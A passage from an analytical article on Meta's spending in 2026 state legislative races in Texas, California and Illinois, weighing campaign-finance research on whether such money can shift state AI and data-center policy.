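| Texas House, average winner's spending, 2018 | $354,099 | 113 | 184 | Transparency USA |
| Texas House, fifth-costliest Republican primary, 2022 | $793,130 | 50 | 82 | Ballotpedia |
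| Illinois legislature, average of 50 districts, 2022 | $1.12 million | 36 | 58 | AdImpact |
| California Assembly, average contested race, 2022 | $1.39 million | 29 | 47 | Ballotpedia |
| California Assembly District 47, 2024 | $6.2 million | 6 | 10 | Idyllwild Town Crier |

The Texas average in the first row is far below the cost of a competitive seat. It is eight years old and includes many members who faced no serious opponent. At that average, $65 million would pay for winning campaigns in all 150 Texas House seats. But two of the Texas House members Meta supported in 2026, Morgan Meyer and Janie Lopez, raised $1.55 million and $1.38 million for their 2022 races, according to Ballotpedia. Meta's committee spent about 2% of that sum on Meyer and less than 1% on Lopez.

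A race can also become far more expensive once both sides care about it. The Texas Tribune's *How Texas Speaker Dade Phelan turned the tide to keep his seat* (2024) describes what was almost certainly the costliest House race in the state's history. Phelan spent $11.7 million in under a year, although $5.5 million of that went to fellow House Republicans' campaigns, and his challenger spent $2.1 million. In California's District 67, business groups spent $9.2 million before the 2026 primary, and at that price $40 million would cover four races.

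Campaign costs can vary widely within one state. In Illinois, six state Senate races in 2022 cost at least $2.6 million each, and no other cost more than $300,000. A company could easily become the largest spender in one of the inexpensive races, but many of them attract little money because the winner is predictable.

Meta had also divided its money by state. After the refunds, it had at most $23 million for states other than California, enough to match the spending in about 20 average Illinois races, and $17 million for California, enough for about 12 races there. That could make Meta the leading donor in a dozen or two competitive districts, but it is far too little to elect a majority, which takes 76 members in the Texas House, 60 in the Illinois House and 41 in the California Assembly. However, a company doesn't need to elect a majority if a few votes will decide a bill.

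Meta did not try to dominate many races outside California. In Texas, it spent an average of $27,000 per House member, about 8% of what a winner spent in 2018. It spent more in Illinois, about $174,000 per candidate, and three of the four lost.

### Hope and fear

Spending can also affect legislators who never receive any of it. Ian Vandewalker, an expert on money in politics at New York University's Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably at least listen to an industry that spends heavily on elections. He said policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry" by opposing the industry. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, said AI money would "absolutely" influence Congress's decisions.

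Brian Roberts, who described the AI groups' strategy as electing kindred spirits, expects the spending to have less effect, partly because first-term members may have little say over which policies Congress adopts. Their influence depends largely on which party has the majority and which committees they join.

The two views are partly compatible, since Vandewalker also expects the industry's candidates to vote its way if they win. They differ on whether the spending also influences other legislators. If Roberts is right, policy changes only when seats change hands, and money spent on a losing candidate is wasted. Vandewalker's view implies that a legislator might soften an AI bill even in a district where Meta has never spent money. All three professors and researchers were talking about Congress, but the same question applies to state legislatures.

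*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models how such fear could work. In the model, an interest group gives money to a legislator who supports it, or to the legislator's opponent if the legislator refuses. Suppose, using invented sums, that the group offers the legislator $10,000 and threatens to give the opponent $100,000. If the legislator goes along, public records show only the $10,000 gift, even though the legislator was responding to a difference of $110,000. An explicit bargain like this would be illegal, so legislators would have to guess what a donor might do.

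The model predicts that special interests will give to only one side of a race and will mainly support candidates who are going to win easily. Meta's small donations to Texas incumbents fit that pattern, but a wish for goodwill would explain them just as well. The threat also has to be believable, but Meta's own committees are not known to have attacked anyone.

Researchers disagree about whether the possibility of corporate spending changes state laws. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) studied states whose bans on corporate election spending were struck down by the *Citizens United* ruling. They compared each one with a weighted mix of unaffected states that had a similar record before 2010. After the ruling, top corporate tax rates in the affected states fell by about 4% relative to the comparison, which would reduce a rate of 7% to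 about 6.7%. The fall was about 8% in the eight states that had banned spending by companies but not by unions.

Rules for civil lawsuits also became friendlier to defendants, which would interest Meta, given its legal troubles. Laws on abortion, guns and the compulsory purchase of land, in which companies as a whole have little at stake, did not change significantly. Independent spending by companies and unions came to only about a fifth of what candidates raised. Gilens and colleagues argue that companies may not need to spend enormous sums, as long as officeholders know the companies could spend more when threatened.

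Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling and found no significant effect on tax rates, tax revenue or tax breaks for individual firms. They compared 21 states that had bans with 27 that did not, before and after 2010, and could rule out effects larger than the average tax change that states ordinarily make. The 2023 journal version does not rule out a moderate effect on corporate tax rates and revenue. A cut of 0.3 percentage points may well be within that range, so the two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Any effect was probably small, even though companies generally agree on wanting lower taxes. They are less united on AI, where Anthropic funds a campaign for stricter rules.

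### Why companies give so little

Tiffany Muller, head of the campaign group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune that AI donors expect a return on their investment. Economists have long wondered why companies don't invest far more in politics. Gordon Tullock raised the question in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the question still applied. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million for the 2000 elections, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts that year. Another economist had estimated that $192,000 in donations from the sugar industry saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

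If returns like that were common, companies would give more. But 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC gifts to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is a form of consumption, meaning that people donate because they care about politics, much as they might give to a charity.

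This explains small gifts from individuals better than it explains $65 million from one company's treasury. But the puzzle still applies to Meta, which earns $65 million in less than half a day. If Meta's executives believed that every extra million reliably bought better state laws, they would have had little reason to stop at $65 million or take $25 million back. Chamon and Kaplan would answer that donors can get much of what they want by threatening to spend money, without actually spending it. A simpler explanation is that the spending has little effect on policy.

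### Access

The clearest evidence that donors get something in return is about meetings with officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. A third of the offices, chosen at random, received an email describing the members as donors, while the rest received an otherwise identical email describing them as constituents.

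| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | Kalla and Broockman |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | Kalla and Broockman |
| Any senior staff member or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | Kalla and Broockman |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | Kalla and Broockman |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but over three times as likely to get one with somebody senior. These percentages are based on small numbers. About 12 of the 64 offices that heard from "donors" offered a senior person, compared with 7 of the other 127. Even so, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

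The email didn't say that anyone had given to the legislator. The offices may have assumed that someone had, or they may have been thinking of future gifts. The second explanation would support Vandewalker's view that money affects people who haven't received any. The result doesn't show that access changes votes. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the experiment, and the share was the same in both groups.

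In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, however, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to city governments in five states, including California and Texas, and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. Officials are legally required to answer records requests but don't have to grant meetings, so they have less room to favour donors when handling records requests.

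Access is probably the least important reason for Meta to spend on elections, because the company already has so much of it. Being described as donors helps unknown constituents a lot in getting meetings, but one of the world's largest companies, with dozens of lobbyists and plans for data centers in a legislator's state, can usually get a meeting anyway. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists other ways that large companies gain influence, including charitable giving, political connections, public advocacy and mobilising their employees. Meta's gifts to non-profits at the request of Californian officials are an example of such charitable giving. The effect of any campaign gift would be hard to separate from these other sources of influence.

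### The risk of backlash

In Kalla and Broockman's research on persuasion, campaigns seemed able to change votes in a general election in exceptional cases, when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side worked hard to find persuadable voters and tell them about it. Support for data centers could be such a position in many places, which should worry AI donors.

Democrats evidently thought spending on this scale could change state AI policy. In *The AI Election* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project counted 136 races in which campaigns ran advertisements on "tech accountability": 100 for the US House, 19 for governor and 17 for the Senate. These included every race for governor that the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rated a toss-up, and 86% of the toss-up Senate races. The Tech Oversight Project found that 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones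 used the theme. From 2020 to 2024, by its count, only two Democratic advertisements mentioned Big Tech. By some estimates, the tech accountability advertisements cost $60 million, almost as much as Meta put into its two large committees.

The group campaigns against large technology companies, and it set a low bar for counting a race. It searched broadcast captions and online advertising libraries from July to October for terms such as "data center", "surveillance" and "kids online", and counted a race if it found a single advertisement. It could not search streaming television or every station, so it may also have missed some races. Campaigns usually test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the count shows what they expected to work, but not whether it did. In Nebraska, for example, Senator Pete Ricketts won despite an advertisement attacking him over tax breaks for Meta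 and Zuckerberg.

Polls give some support to the campaigns' judgement. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an article in In These Times, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centers a key issue in choosing whom to support for Congress. Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, who wrote the article, work with the campaign group Make the Road Action. More than 77% of the voters their group surveyed in northeastern Pennsylvania were worried about the growth of data centers, though a campaign group's own canvass is much weaker evidence than a national poll.

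Llerena and Oshiro argue that technology money backfired. They calculate that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir, a data analysis company, lost their seats. But many Republicans in close races would have lost anyway in such a good year for Democrats. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat friendly to the technology industry, is a better example for their case because the national swing can't explain his loss to a progressive. But several business-backed Democrats won state legislative races in California the same day.

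State legislative races get little attention, which probably protects Meta from some of this anger during a campaign, but the backlash may matter more after the election. Donors tend to have the most influence on subjects that voters ignore, and voters no longer ignore data centers. A Texas legislator whose constituents are angry about water and electricity bills has a good reason to vote against Meta, and $27,000 of advertising is unlikely to outweigh it.

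### State policy since the spending

Meta's spending has had little time to affect state laws through new legislators. Texas holds regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so its first regular session since Meta set up its committees opens in January 2027. California's new legislators take office on 7 December 2026. In Illinois, Meta's committee gained at most one new ally in a legislature of 177 members. If the spending influenced any law or veto in these states during 2026, it almost certainly did so through officials already in office.

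Texas in 2025 and Colorado in May 2026 also softened AI laws without any known election spending by Meta. A weaker bill in 2027 would be poor evidence that Meta's spending had changed policy, since ordinary lobbying, lawsuits or a cautious governor could produce the same result.

Meta's money has the best chance of affecting policy in California. Because Democrats gained seats in the Assembly, it now takes slightly more than 20 of them to block a bill there that has no Republican support. The nine or more business-backed Democrats who won in November could supply a good part of that number, although they are divided between two chambers and some may have replaced members who would have voted the same way. They also won with help from many donors besides Meta, including Airbnb and apartment owners, and that help did not commit them to a position on chatbots.

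Texas legislators will take up data centers in the 2027 session. House Speaker Dustin Burrows and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, strongly influence which bills reach a vote, so Roberts's doubts about first-term members apply in Texas too.

The session will also test Roberts's and Vandewalker's views more fairly than the election results do. Meta supported eight sitting House members there, who all have voting records from before its committees existed. If those who return vote on technology much as they did in 2025, Meta was probably helping people who already agreed with it. If members Meta didn't support shift toward its positions, that would fit Vandewalker's theory better, but angry constituents will be pushing many of them the other way.
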